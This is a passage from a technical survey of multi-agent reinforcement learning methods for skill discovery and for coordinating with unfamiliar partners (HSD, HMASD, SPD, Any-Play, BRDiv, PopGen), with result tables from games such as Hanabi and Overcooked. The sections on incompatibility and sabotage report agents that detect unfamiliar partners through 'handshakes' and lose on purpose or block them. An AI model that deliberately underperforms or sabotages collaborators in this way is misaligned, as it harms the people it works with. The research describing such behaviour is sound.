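| What the robots do | Joint discriminator | A's own discriminator | B's own discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A goes to one of four corners, B stands still | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0 |
| Each goes to one of four corners | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Each pushes one side of the box, but not the same side | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Both push the same side and the box moves | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |

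The joint discriminator gives full reward even if B never moves, because A's position already identifies the label. Separate discriminators give B a reason to move but not to help move the box, because a robot leaning on the south side of the box is just as recognisable whether or not the box slides.

The designer could show the discriminators only the box's position. With a shared label, the robots then earn 1.39 nats only if they push together. If each robot has its own label, they choose the same side a quarter of the time. The rest of the time the box doesn't move and the discriminators do no better than chance, so each robot averages 0.35 nats. A joint discriminator with restricted input therefore solves the problem, but only if the designer already knows that the box is important.

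### Agreeing on a goal

Choosing goals independently causes problems even when the goals are known in advance. In *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments*, Nisioti, Masquil and colleagues (2022) put two agents in a room with six landmarks. Each agent draws one of 21 goals at random and earns a reward if it is met. Six goals require reaching a single landmark, and the other 15 require the two agents to occupy a particular pair of landmarks at the same time.

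If one agent draws a pair of landmarks, only three of its partner's 21 goals let both succeed: the same pair, or either landmark in it. Both agents draw the same pair in only 3.4 percent of episodes. In evaluation, Nisioti and colleagues gave both agents the same goal, with these results:

| How the agents chose goals in training | Evaluation reward |
|---|---|
| Independently | 0.828 |
| Same goal in half of the episodes, otherwise independently | 0.913 |
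| Same goal in every episode | 0.917 |
| By sending a message first | 0.914 |

Sharing a goal half of the time was almost as good as sharing one every time. When goals were drawn independently, telling each agent its partner's goal helped very little. The agents learned to recognise incompatible goals but still wasted most of the episodes in which they occurred. In a smaller room with three landmarks, independent agents caught up with the others.

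The last row of the table comes from a method that needs no central control. Before each episode, a randomly chosen leader draws a goal and sends one of 30 messages, which have no meaning at first. The follower chooses its own goal after receiving the message. Each agent records the average reward it has earned with every combination of goal and message, and uses these averages to choose messages as leader and goals as follower. The agents develop a shared code because matching goals earn more reward.

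Agents that trained on shared goals also learned which of them should go to which landmark. For a given pair of landmarks, an agent went to its preferred one 92 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for agents trained independently. This division works well with a familiar partner but may not with a new one.

The goals in this experiment came from a fixed list, each with its own test of success, so the agents weren't discovering skills. The method also covers only two agents. But the same arithmetic applies to teammates that draw skill labels independently, and the problem gets worse as the number of labels grows.

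### HSD: individual skills with a team reward

Agents can learn to choose labels that work well together instead of drawing them at random. Yang, Borovikov and Zha (2020) present a method for this, called HSD, in *Hierarchical Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Skill Discovery*. They tested it in a simplified simulator of team sports with three players on each side.

Each player has a high-level policy that picks a skill every ten steps and a low-level policy that carries it out. A decoder, which does the job of the discriminator, tries to identify the skill from those ten steps. It sees changes in the player's observations, as in VALOR, but not where the other players are. The low-level policy earns

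r = α × (team reward) + (1 − α) × p(z|τ)

where τ is the ten-step segment and p(z|τ) is the probability that the decoder gives the correct skill. The team earns 1 point for a goal and loses 1 for conceding one, with smaller rewards for winning and keeping the ball.

Training starts with α = 1, so the players at first learn only from the team reward. Whenever the team wins more than 70 percent of its evaluation games, α falls by 0.01, down to a minimum of 0.6. The low-level policies learn independently. The high-level policies learn together through QMIX, which combines the players' value estimates into one for the team. The combined value always rises with each player's own estimate, so the best joint choice consists of each player's own best choice. Three players choosing among four skills can therefore find the best of 64 combinations by each choosing separately.

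The two parts of the reward are on very different scales. A goal is worth 1 point and ends the episode, but a recognisable skill can earn up to 1 point for each ten-step segment. At α = 0.6, ten perfectly recognisable segments would earn 4 points and a goal 0.6. This may be why Yang, Borovikov and Zha found that training became unstable when they lowered α too early or in larger steps.

With four skills, the players developed distinct roles. Players using one skill scored the most goals, those using another took the most shots, those using a third specialised in stealing the ball, and those using the fourth mostly moved up the field. Players often combined the skills sensibly, with one defending while the other two attacked. At nearly every moment, at least one player was using the defensive skill.

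But it is hard to tell how much the decoder's reward contributed. The finished teams won 46 percent of their games against a scripted opponent. A team with that win rate would pass the 70 percent mark in only about one in a hundred 20-game evaluations, so the weight on the team reward may have stayed close to 1.

The skills didn't make the team stronger either. Yang, Borovikov and Zha describe the final performance of HSD, QMIX and independent learning as equal within the margin of error. In their separate test of the finished teams, however, QMIX without skills won 55 percent of its games and lost 23 percent, while HSD lost 39 percent. Independent learners won 36 percent and lost 46 percent. But HSD learned faster and coped better when scripted players replaced some of its teammates.

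HSD depends on the team reward at both levels. The version whose low-level policies earned only the decoder's reward did worst, and a version with two hand-written rewards, one for scoring and one for stealing the ball, did best. Yang, Borovikov and Zha deliberately left out skills that need two or more players. So HSD produces diversity between individual roles, and any cooperation has to come from the team reward.

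A contest against an opponent can provide similar guidance. Rho, Kim and colleagues argue that rewarding agents for winning teaches them useful actions such as striking and blocking, and that mutual information separates these actions into skills a person can select.

Agents with similar observations also tend to choose the same skill. *Heterogeneous Skill Learning for Multi-agent Tasks* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) addresses this weakness with a method called HSL, which learns a vector for each skill and pushes these vectors apart. Early in training, HSL also rewards agents for varying their choice of skill. It adds the term I(A;Z|O), where O is an agent's observation, to reward skills for differing in their actions. DIAYN subtracts the corresponding term, but counting actions makes sense in football, where passing and shooting from the same spot are different skills.

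HSL won more often than HSD and five other methods on hard maps of the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), in which each agent controls one soldier or vehicle in a battle. Compared with CDS, which gives every agent its own extra network, HSL's win rate was about 10 percentage points higher on one map and about 20 points higher on another. The skill policies learned from the team reward as well as the diversity reward, so these wins don't show what the diversity reward could do by itself.

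### HMASD: a skill for the team and one for each member

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Skill Discovery*, combine joint and separate discriminators in a method called HMASD. In football, for example, a counter-attack is a team skill, while passing and dribbling are individual skills. HMASD has three parts:

1. A coordinator sees the whole state and every agent's observation. Every k steps, it picks a team skill Z, then an individual skill for each agent in turn. Each choice takes the earlier ones into account, so the coordinator can avoid giving two agents the same job.
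2. A low-level policy, shared by all the agents, chooses each agent's actions from its own observation and individual skill.
3. Two discriminators try to identify the skills. One guesses Z from the whole state, and the other guesses an agent's individual skill zᵢ from its observation oᵢ and Z.

Choosing the agents' skills one at a time also keeps the number of options manageable. With three agents and ten individual skills, the coordinator chooses three times among ten skills instead of once among 1,000 combinations.

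The low-level reward for agent i is

rᵢ = λ_e r + λ_D log q(Z|s′) + λ_d log q(zᵢ|oᵢ′,Z)

where r is the team reward and the three λs are weights. The coordinator learns from the team reward alone, added up over the k steps between its choices. The formula leaves out DIAYN's constant, −log p(z).

In the box example, this reward would stop B from standing idle, because B's individual skill would then be unrecognisable. But it would still give two robots pushing different sides as much credit for diversity as two robots moving the box, and only the team reward distinguishes these cases.

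#### Alice and Bob

Yang, Yang and colleagues first tried HMASD in a small game on an 8 × 8 grid. Two agents, Alice and Bob, have to collect a red and a blue diamond. An agent can pick up a diamond only while the other stands on the button of the same colour. The team earns a reward only after collecting both.

HMASD had two team skills and four individual skills, and the coordinator chose skills twice in each 100-step episode. One team skill came to correspond to collecting the blue diamond and the other to collecting the red one. Each individual skill took an agent to one of the four objects. To collect the blue diamond, for example, the coordinator sent one agent to the blue button and the other to the blue diamond.

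The weight λ_e was zero here, so the low-level policy learned from the discriminators alone. This result is the best evidence that the two discriminators can produce useful parts for a joint task. But the game suited the method. The number of labels exactly matched the number of diamonds and objects, and the buttons were at the top of the grid and the diamonds at the bottom, so skills that spread out would tend to end near them. The coordinator still needed the team reward to learn which skills to combine.

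#### StarCraft and Overcooked

For harder tasks, Yang, Yang and colleagues used three small SMAC maps, with a reward of 1 for winning and 0 otherwise, and set λ_e to 100. On the map with three marines on each side, agents with a fully recognisable set of skills receive at most 0.66 more per step than agents with an unrecognisable one, or about 66 over a 100-step episode. A win adds 100, which is more than the agents can gain from the discriminators.

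HMASD clearly beat the other methods on all three maps. MAPPO and MAT, two strong algorithms that don't use skills, never learned to win with this reward. MASER, which sets subgoals for the agents, worked on only one map.

In Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, two agents put onions in a pot and deliver the soup, and the team earns 20 points for each delivery. Yang, Yang and colleagues compared HMASD with EITI and EDTI, two methods that add bonuses for individual and joint exploration. The table gives average final scores and, for HMASD only, the spread between runs.

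| Kitchen | HMASD | Soups delivered by HMASD | Better of EITI and EDTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped room | 236 ± 8 | 11.8 | 0.12 |
| Asymmetric advantages | 295 ± 85 | 14.8 | 0.01 |
| Coordination ring | 80 ± 98 | 4.0 | 0 |

The large spread in the last kitchen suggests that some runs failed completely. Across Alice and Bob, the SMAC maps and the kitchens, 26 of 35 runs learned meaningful behaviour. On SMAC, each run ended up winning either all of its games or none.

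Ablations showed that most parts of HMASD were necessary. Performance fell with only team skills, with only individual skills, or with randomly assigned skills. Without the discriminators' rewards, HMASD failed on most of the maps and kitchens tested. Performance also fell sharply when the low level did not receive the team reward, even though the coordinator still did.

Only 12 of 50 individual skills learned on SMAC helped the team. In one run with three marines, giving every marine the same skill made them spread out in an arc and shoot at one enemy at a time, which won the battle. Another skill took them to an empty corner of the map, and a third made them approach the enemy without attacking in time. Single-agent methods have the same problem of irrelevant diversity. Weighting the team reward heavily didn't prevent it here, because that reward is zero until the team wins.

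HMASD also solves an easier coordination problem than HSD, because its coordinator needs to see the whole state even after training, although only once every 10 to 50 steps, while HSD's players choose skills from their own observations. Performance varied greatly with the number of skills, so a designer has to tune that number for each task. Like HSD, HMASD aims for diversity that helps with one task, and these tests didn't measure coverage or reuse the skills elsewhere.

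### Training a team without any reward

*SPD* (Jiang, Shao and colleagues, 2022) removes the team reward from skill learning. The paper starts by criticizing DIAYN with a joint discriminator for rewarding differences between states but not between the ways agents work together. Three robots could form the same triangle in ten different parts of a room and count as having ten skills.

SPD instead compares the relationships between agents. At each step, it builds a graph with a node for every agent and labels each connection with the distance between the two agents' observations, which in the experiments was the distance between their positions. It then compares graphs using the Gromov–Wasserstein discrepancy, which matches the nodes of one graph to those of another as closely as possible and measures how much the distances still differ.

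For example, three agents might form a triangle with sides of 1 metre, or a line with gaps of 1 metre. Two of the three distances between agents are the same in both shapes, but the third is 1 metre in the triangle and 2 metres in the line. With equal weight on every agent, the discrepancy is √(2/9), or 0.47. Moving the whole triangle or swapping two of its agents gives a discrepancy of zero.

SPD trains a separate set of policies for each team skill. After an episode, it finds the other team skill with the most similar formations and pairs the graphs of the two skills' formations. The reward at each step is the difference between the paired graphs. Pairing can match the same formation at different times, so a team can't earn reward just by doing the same thing later.

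Jiang, Shao and colleagues trained ten team skills in a predator–prey game with no task reward, using SPD, DIAYN and WURL (which rewards a team for visiting states far from those its other skills visit). They then trained a discriminator to identify the skill from the state and measured how much the formations differed.

| Method | Skills identified correctly | Difference between formations, scaled |
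|---|---|---|
| DIAYN | 59.9% | 0.040 |
| WURL | 58.7% | 0.004 |
| SPD | 58.6% | 1.0 |

All three sets of skills were about equally recognisable, but only SPD's had clearly different formations. SPD had an advantage on the formation measure because it trained on it. Still, the similar recognisability scores show that a joint discriminator can miss differences in formation almost entirely.

SPD doesn't guarantee that every robot takes part. With two robots, the graph contains only one distance, so A could produce different graphs by standing at different distances from B while B does nothing. Distances between the robots also don't show whether the box has moved. Jiang, Shao and colleagues allow other measures of the relationship between agents, including how much one influences another, but these take more computation.

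The football experiment tests whether the skills transfer. Three attackers faced a defender and a goalkeeper, and SPD trained 20 team skills for a million steps without a task reward. Some teams dribbled and made long passes, others passed and shot, and others ran back to defend. Jiang, Shao and colleagues then tried every team skill on the real task, kept the one with the highest score and trained it further with QMIX.

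They repeated this on four versions of the task where, depending on the version, players started at random positions, could use the whole field or carried on after losing the ball. The team that started from SPD learned faster and won more often in all four. Starting from DIAYN was mostly no better than starting from scratch. SPD gives the clearest evidence among the team methods discussed here that reward-free practice can transfer, although all four tasks were versions of the same football drill.

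### Covering the joint state space

Another group of methods aims directly at coverage and has no discriminator to discourage exploration. *Scalable Multi-agent Covering Option Discovery based on Kronecker Graphs* (Chen, Lan and colleagues, 2023) builds options that connect states that are hard to reach from each other.

For a single agent, the method treats states as points on a graph and possible moves as connections. It then uses the graph's Fiedler vector to give each state a number, so that states that are well connected to each other get similar numbers. In a corridor of four cells, the numbers are −1, −0.41, 0.41 and 1. An option that leads from the state with the lowest number to the state with the highest adds a shortcut where the graph is poorly connected.

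Learning such options separately can fail for a team. In an example from Chen, Lan and colleagues, agent 1 moves between cells 1 and 2, while agent 2 moves along a corridor of cells 1 to 4. Both agents move at every step, and each move switches the agent's cell number between odd and even, so the sum of the two numbers stays even if it starts even. From (1,1), the team can reach (2,2) but never (1,2).

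Separate options would connect the two ends of each agent's own corridor, which doesn't help because a jump from cell 1 to cell 4 also changes odd to even. A joint option such as "go from (1,2) to (1,3)" connects the two halves, although agent 1 has to wait while agent 2 moves.

Finding joint options directly takes far too much computation. With n agents and m states per agent, there are mⁿ joint states, and the number of operations grows with the cube of that number. Four agents with 100 states each would require on the order of 10²⁴ operations. Chen, Lan and colleagues approximate the joint graph by combining the agents' separate graphs, which takes about nm³ operations, or four million for the same example.

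The options were tested in mazes where the team earned a reward only if every agent was in the goal area at the same time, and the agents couldn't sense where the goal was. With four agents, a team with joint options learned the task in about 400 episodes, while teams with separate options or no options failed. For six agents, options for random pairs were enough if the agents in each pair always chose the same option. In a version where agents blocked each other, the method still worked when collisions affected up to 63 percent of steps.

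These results are good evidence that joint options improve coverage, but only of places that the agents can reach separately. The approximation is exact only when agents don't affect each other's movements. If a box moves only when two robots push it together, neither robot's own graph includes the box moving, so the combined graph doesn't either. The method also requires agents to share their observations.

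Steleac and Sridharan (2025), in *Inter-Agent Relative Representations for Multi-Agent Option Discovery*, focus on how far apart the agents are in each part of the state. They estimate an imaginary state in which the team would be as closely aligned as possible, then measure the team's distance from it. Like SPD's graphs, this measure describes relationships within the team, but it is used to build options that help the agents synchronise. In two simulated settings, these options led to better coordination on later tasks than other kinds of options did.

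### Learning group skills from recorded games

A team may also need skills for subgroups. Seven marines might split into three who attack together, two who cover them and two who act alone. *Variational Offline Multi-agent Skill Discovery* (Chen, Lan and Aggarwal, 2025) learns such skills from recorded games without further practice.

The method, VO-MASD, cuts the recordings into segments of five steps. An encoder turns each agent's segment into a vector, and another network sorts the agents into groups. The algorithm then replaces each group's vectors with the closest entry in a codebook, a limited list of learned patterns. A decoder has to reproduce the recorded actions from that entry. Because the list is short, its entries have to capture common patterns. Reinforcement learning trains the grouping network, rewarding groupings that make the actions easier to reproduce.

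VO-MASD has two main versions. In VO-MASD-3D, an entry for three agents is a fixed combination of three individual codes. In VO-MASD-Hier, each agent has an individual code and shares another code with its group. On a new task, the decoder stays fixed and the agents learn only which skills to use, a choice they make every five steps.

Chen, Lan and Aggarwal learned skills from SMAC battles with three or five marines on each side, then tested them in battles with seven and ten. They also learned skills from a battle with mixed units, called MMM, and tested them on MMM2, a much harder version. VO-MASD-Hier did best on the two hardest unseen tasks, the battle with ten marines and MMM2. Individual skills and ODIS, an earlier method that also learns from recorded games, generally did worse, especially on unseen tasks.

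Agents consistently did better when they could choose freely among the individual codes inside VO-MASD-3D's group skills than when they used the fixed combinations. It seems that learning in groups produced better individual skills, but that a fixed combination could be too rigid for a new battle.

Chen, Lan and Aggarwal then made the unseen tasks harder by rewarding teams only for eliminating every enemy. MAPPO and QMIX never won, and HMASD also failed on all three tasks, but teams using VO-MASD's skills learned to win. In SMACv2, which randomises the units and starting positions, skills that VO-MASD learned from battles with three and five units per side also worked better in battles with seven per side than skills HMASD learned on that task itself.

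The comparison with HMASD favours VO-MASD, because HMASD had to discover its skills while learning the new task, whereas VO-MASD started with recordings of teams that MAPPO had already trained with ordinary rewards on related tasks. Those teams had done the exploration, and their rewards had determined which behaviours were recorded. VO-MASD therefore addresses transfer, including transfer to larger teams, but it adds no coverage, and its skills are only as diverse as the recorded play.

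## Unfamiliar partners: diverse play styles in Any-Play

In most of the team methods above, agents are tested with the partners they trained with. But a robot that helps in someone's kitchen has to cooperate with a person it has never met, and a program in an online game may have to cooperate with other developers' programs. Researchers call the problem of cooperating with unfamiliar partners zero-shot coordination. Varied skills have a new use here, because a practice partner with many skills can prepare another agent for strangers.

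### Private conventions

In a simple game, two players each press a red or a blue button at the same time and earn 1 point if the colours match. During training, a slight lean towards red makes red more rewarding for both players, and they come to press it every time. Another training run may settle on blue in the same way. Each pair scores 1 in self-play, where agents play with the partners they trained with. In cross-play, which pairs agents from separate runs, a red player meets a blue player half of the time, so the average score is 0.5.

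Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) report in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* that such scores are usually shown in a matrix with a row and a column for every training run. Self-play scores lie on the diagonal and cross-play scores everywhere else. The difference between their averages, here 0.5, indicates how much the agents rely on arbitrary conventions.

Practice with varied partners can narrow the gap if the game has several rounds. Over ten rounds, an agent that always presses red scores 10 with a red partner and 0 with a blue one, or 5 on average. An agent that has practised with both kinds can learn to copy its partner's last press. It guesses in the first round and is right in the other nine, so it averages 9.5. But two copiers average only 5 with each other. They score 10 if they start on the same colour and 0 if they start on different colours, because each then switches to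 the other's colour in every round.

### The specializer and the accommodator

Lucas and Allen (2022), in *Any-Play*, use DIAYN's reward to create the varied partners. One agent, the specializer, receives a latent variable z, which they call its intent. Each value of z produces a play style, which is a skill that also has to score in the game. The other agent, the accommodator, doesn't receive z and has to play well with every style. Both earn

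r = r_game + λ log q(z|o)

where o is the accommodator's observation, q is the discriminator and λ sets how much a recognisable style counts. Training on one game runs as follows:

1. The algorithm draws z uniformly from N intents and gives it to the specializer.
2. On each turn, the specializer acts on its observation and z, and the accommodator acts on its observation alone.
3. The discriminator estimates z from what the accommodator has observed so far.
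4. Both agents receive the shared reward.
5. Supervised learning trains the discriminator to predict z, and reinforcement learning updates both policies.

The discriminator only supplies a reward in DIAYN's training loop, whereas in Any-Play it shares the accommodator's memory network. Learning to identify a style therefore also gives the accommodator information it can act on.

The formula leaves out DIAYN's constant, −log p(z), so with 16 intents and a discriminator that performs at chance, every turn lowers the reward by 2.77λ. Early in training, the agents may therefore earn more reward by ending a game quickly. The paper's pseudocode also adds the discriminator's error to the reward instead of subtracting it. This is presumably a misprint, since adding the error would teach the specializer to hide its intent.

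### A guessing game and Hanabi

Lucas and Allen first tried the method on a guessing game. Player 1 sees a cat or a dog, then can send Player 2 a 0 or a 1, lose 5 points to lift a curtain and show the animal, or leave and gain 1 point. Player 2 then guesses the animal, gaining 10 points if right and losing 10 if wrong, or leaves and gains 0.5. Agents trained in self-play agree on a code and score 10, but agents with opposite codes score −10 when paired. Agents that haven't trained together do best if Player 1 lifts the curtain, which gives them a score of 5.

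With four intents, ten separately trained agents all coordinated with one another at this score. Player 1 has four actions, and λ was large enough for it to use all of them to signal its intent. Its messages therefore carried no information about the animal, and Player 2 learned to rely only on the curtain. The style reward removed the private code but lowered the score during training. If each intent leads to a different action, the pair averages only 1.75 points per game (1 for leaving, 0.5 for either message and 5 for the curtain). With any other number of intents from one to six, some pairs still failed to coordinate.

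The main test was two-player Hanabi, a card game in which players build five coloured stacks in numerical order, for up to 25 points. Players see their partner's cards but not their own and can give only a few hints, so conventions are valuable. For example, a colour hint might mean "play this card".

Lucas and Allen added Any-Play to the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), a strong self-play method, with and without AUX, an extra task of predicting hidden information. They used 16 or 64 intents and tested only the accommodators. The accommodators and 104 agents from earlier work made a pool of 128 agents from nine algorithms. Every pairing played 2,500 games.

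Two of the other algorithms were designed for cross-play. Other-Play shuffles the card colours between partners during training, so that conventions tied to a particular colour fail. Off-belief learning trains agents to interpret earlier moves as if a random player had made them, which leads separate runs to the same policy. The last column of the table covers partners trained with three algorithms that weren't designed for cross-play.

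| Algorithm | With itself | Other runs of the same algorithm | Other algorithms | Partners not designed for strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.9 | 4.5 | 7.3 | – |
| SAD + Any-Play | 21.6 | 13.5 | 10.3 | 6.4 |
| SAD + AUX | 24.1 | 17.7 | 13.1 | 5.9 |
| SAD + AUX + Other-Play | 24.1 | 22.1 | 13.1 | 5.6 |
| SAD + AUX + Any-Play | 22.5 | 20.4 | 14.2 | 7.4 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.2 | 24.2 | 5.2 | 1.0 |

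*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) proposed cross-play between runs of one algorithm as an easy test of whether agents might cooperate with people. The last row is a strong argument against relying on this test, because agents trained with off-belief learning play almost perfectly with one another and very badly with all other partners.

Any-Play with AUX did best in the last two columns, but its lead was modest. AUX alone raised SAD's score with other algorithms from 7.3 to 13.1, and Any-Play added another 1.1 points. Without AUX, Other-Play scored 12.2 in that column and Any-Play 10.3. Any-Play also had the lowest self-play scores, possibly because the accommodators trained with specializers but then had to play with copies of themselves, like the two copiers in the button game.

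Lucas and Allen acknowledge that the averages depend on the pool of partners. Of the 104 earlier agents, 92 build on the same learning method, so the pool is less varied than its nine algorithms suggest. Changing only an algorithm's details may matter much less than changing the algorithm itself. Wolski and colleagues trained 11 competent versions of Other-Play in another cooperative game, Yokai, and the average score was 4.89 when partners came from the same version and 4.85 when they came from different versions.

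### Different styles, same response

Any-Play's reward can be maximized even if every play style calls for the same response. Suppose the specializer in the button game always presses red but taps the table once under intent 1 and twice under intent 2. The discriminator can identify the intent and the colours always match, so the reward is at its maximum. The accommodator learns to press red and fails when paired with a partner that presses blue.

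Cui, Lupu and colleagues (2023) make the same objection in *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi*. They add that it applies especially to teams, because the number of possible trajectories grows exponentially with the number of agents.

Rahman, Fosong and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity*, turn the objection into a definition. Two partners differ only superficially if the same response is best for both. Their measure, BRDiv, uses a matrix C in which C_ij is the score of partner i with the best response to partner j:

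BRDiv = Σ C_ii + Σ over i ≠ j of [(C_ii − C_ij) + (C_ii − C_ji)]

In the button game, a red partner and a blue partner score 6 on this measure. Two red partners with different taps score only 2, although a discriminator can tell the partners apart equally easily in both pairs.

Single-agent tests have no equivalent of this matrix. The designer decided whether a bent knee counted as a new skill, by choosing the discriminator's input or supplying labels. With a partner, the game's own reward can determine this instead.

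A second player can also make a seemingly trivial difference important. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) examined an agent that scored 240 in self-play in the smallest kitchen of Overcooked, the cooking game from the previous section. The agent had learned to expect the two cooks to pass each other clockwise. With a partner that went anticlockwise, the score fell to 4.6, although the direction would hardly matter to a cook working alone.

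### Styles that hurt the team

Rahman and colleagues compared BRDiv with their own version of Any-Play, which used a different learning algorithm and let the discriminator see actions as well as states. The comparison therefore tests Any-Play's reward more than the original system. In one game, two agents had to meet in any of four corners of a grid, and in another they had to collect objects in the same order. Learners trained with BRDiv's partners did best overall in both games, though not with every partner.

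The results were different in a cooking game. BRDiv's partners finished the dish in 17 to 20 steps alongside the agents they had trained with, while Any-Play's took 30 to 35. Some of Any-Play's partners put an item down and picked it up again, or stopped working. A discriminator can recognise such habits easily, so the habits can earn a style reward even though they waste time.

Yet learners trained with BRDiv's efficient partners did worse with scripted cooks who could do only part of the job. The other learners had practiced with unreliable partners, which prepared them to finish the work alone. Rahman and colleagues argue that very poor teammates are rare in many applications, but a person new to a game may well be one. A bad style can therefore be useful in a practice partner, even though an agent picking its best skill for a task would discard it.

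The weight on diversity must also be chosen carefully. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025) rewards a group of practice partners for actions that reveal which partner is playing. Without this reward, the partners soon acted almost identically. A very large weight lowered their scores without making them more varied.

### Incompatibility and sabotage

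An alternative is to train partners that score well in self-play but badly with one another. Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul (2023) take this approach in *Generating Diverse Cooperative Agents by Learning Incompatible Policies* because varying states and actions may produce only variations of one solution. But an agent can also get a low cross-play score by recognising an unfamiliar partner and losing on purpose. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) calls the signals that make this possible "handshakes".

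Cui and colleagues measured this kind of sabotage in Hanabi by counting how often an agent played a card it knew couldn't score. Agents trained with a simple version of the incompatibility reward did this 1.1 to 2.4 times per game when paired with the partners they were trained to be incompatible with. Agents trained with Cui and colleagues' own method, ADVERSITY, did it at most 0.1 times per game. ADVERSITY switches partners at random within simulated continuations of the game, so the agent can't tell which partner it is playing with.

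One partner preferred to give number hints. The agent that ADVERSITY trained to be incompatible with it scored 2.2 with that partner but 19.8 with one that preferred colour hints, so it had evidently learned a different convention. The simple method's agent scored 0 and 1.1 with the same two partners, so its style can't be inferred from its low scores.

Lauffer and colleagues found sabotage in the small Overcooked kitchen too. Agents from two incompatibility methods scored 220 and 240 in self-play but only 2 and 1.25 in cross-play, because they stood in front of the plates and blocked their partner. When the researchers required every agent's policy to be the best response to at least one possible partner, which rules out pointless blocking, cross-play scores rose to 240. They conclude that this kitchen offers very little real diversity, so the low scores had been misleading.

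Honest partners can still duplicate one another. *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (Rahman, Cui and Stone, 2024) describes a meeting game with unequal rewards. Under both BRDiv and the measure of Charakorn and colleagues, four partners that use only two of the meeting places score higher than four that each use a different one. Rahman, Cui and Stone instead search directly for partners that need distinct responses, which produced more robust learners.

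In *Diversity Is Not All You Need* (2024), Charakorn and colleagues argue that each partner should also be a specialist. If every partner switches between all the styles, the group may be varied as a whole, but it gives the learner little practice at adapting to any one style. They measure both diversity and specialization with mutual information.

### Describing styles in words

*PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) sets the play styles before training starts. A language model describes different kinds of player, such as a cook who only carries onions, and turns each description into a program. The same model judges from recordings of play whether the program matches its description, and a second model suggests improvements. The learner then practises with these programs as partners.

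Teiletche and colleagues tested the learners with scripted partners that the language models had never seen. The table gives each method's average score with its least compatible partner, and the spread over five runs. The other methods include two that reward diversity, but they do not include Any-Play.

| Game | PopGen | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting at a landmark | 1.41 ± 0.89 | 1.40 ± 0.52 |
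| Collecting food | 0.76 ± 0.16 | 0.73 ± 0.08 |
| Hunting rabbits and stags | 1.33 ± 0.13 | 1.07 ± 0.14 |
| Overcooked | 31.2 ± 44.6 | 11.2 ± 0.5 |

The lead is clear only in the hunting game, because the Overcooked results varied enormously between runs. But the learner did behave more usefully in Overcooked, dividing its time almost evenly between four kitchen jobs according to what its partner neglected, whereas agents trained in self-play never put an onion in a pot. PopGen measures diversity by how much the descriptions differ in meaning, so it can still produce two partners that are described differently but call for the same response.

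Varying the training environment may also help an agent cooperate with unfamiliar partners. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) cites earlier work in which an agent trained only with itself, but in many different environments, became better at cooperating with new partners. Some of the benefit of varied partners may therefore come from facing unfamiliar situations, whether the partner or the environment creates them.
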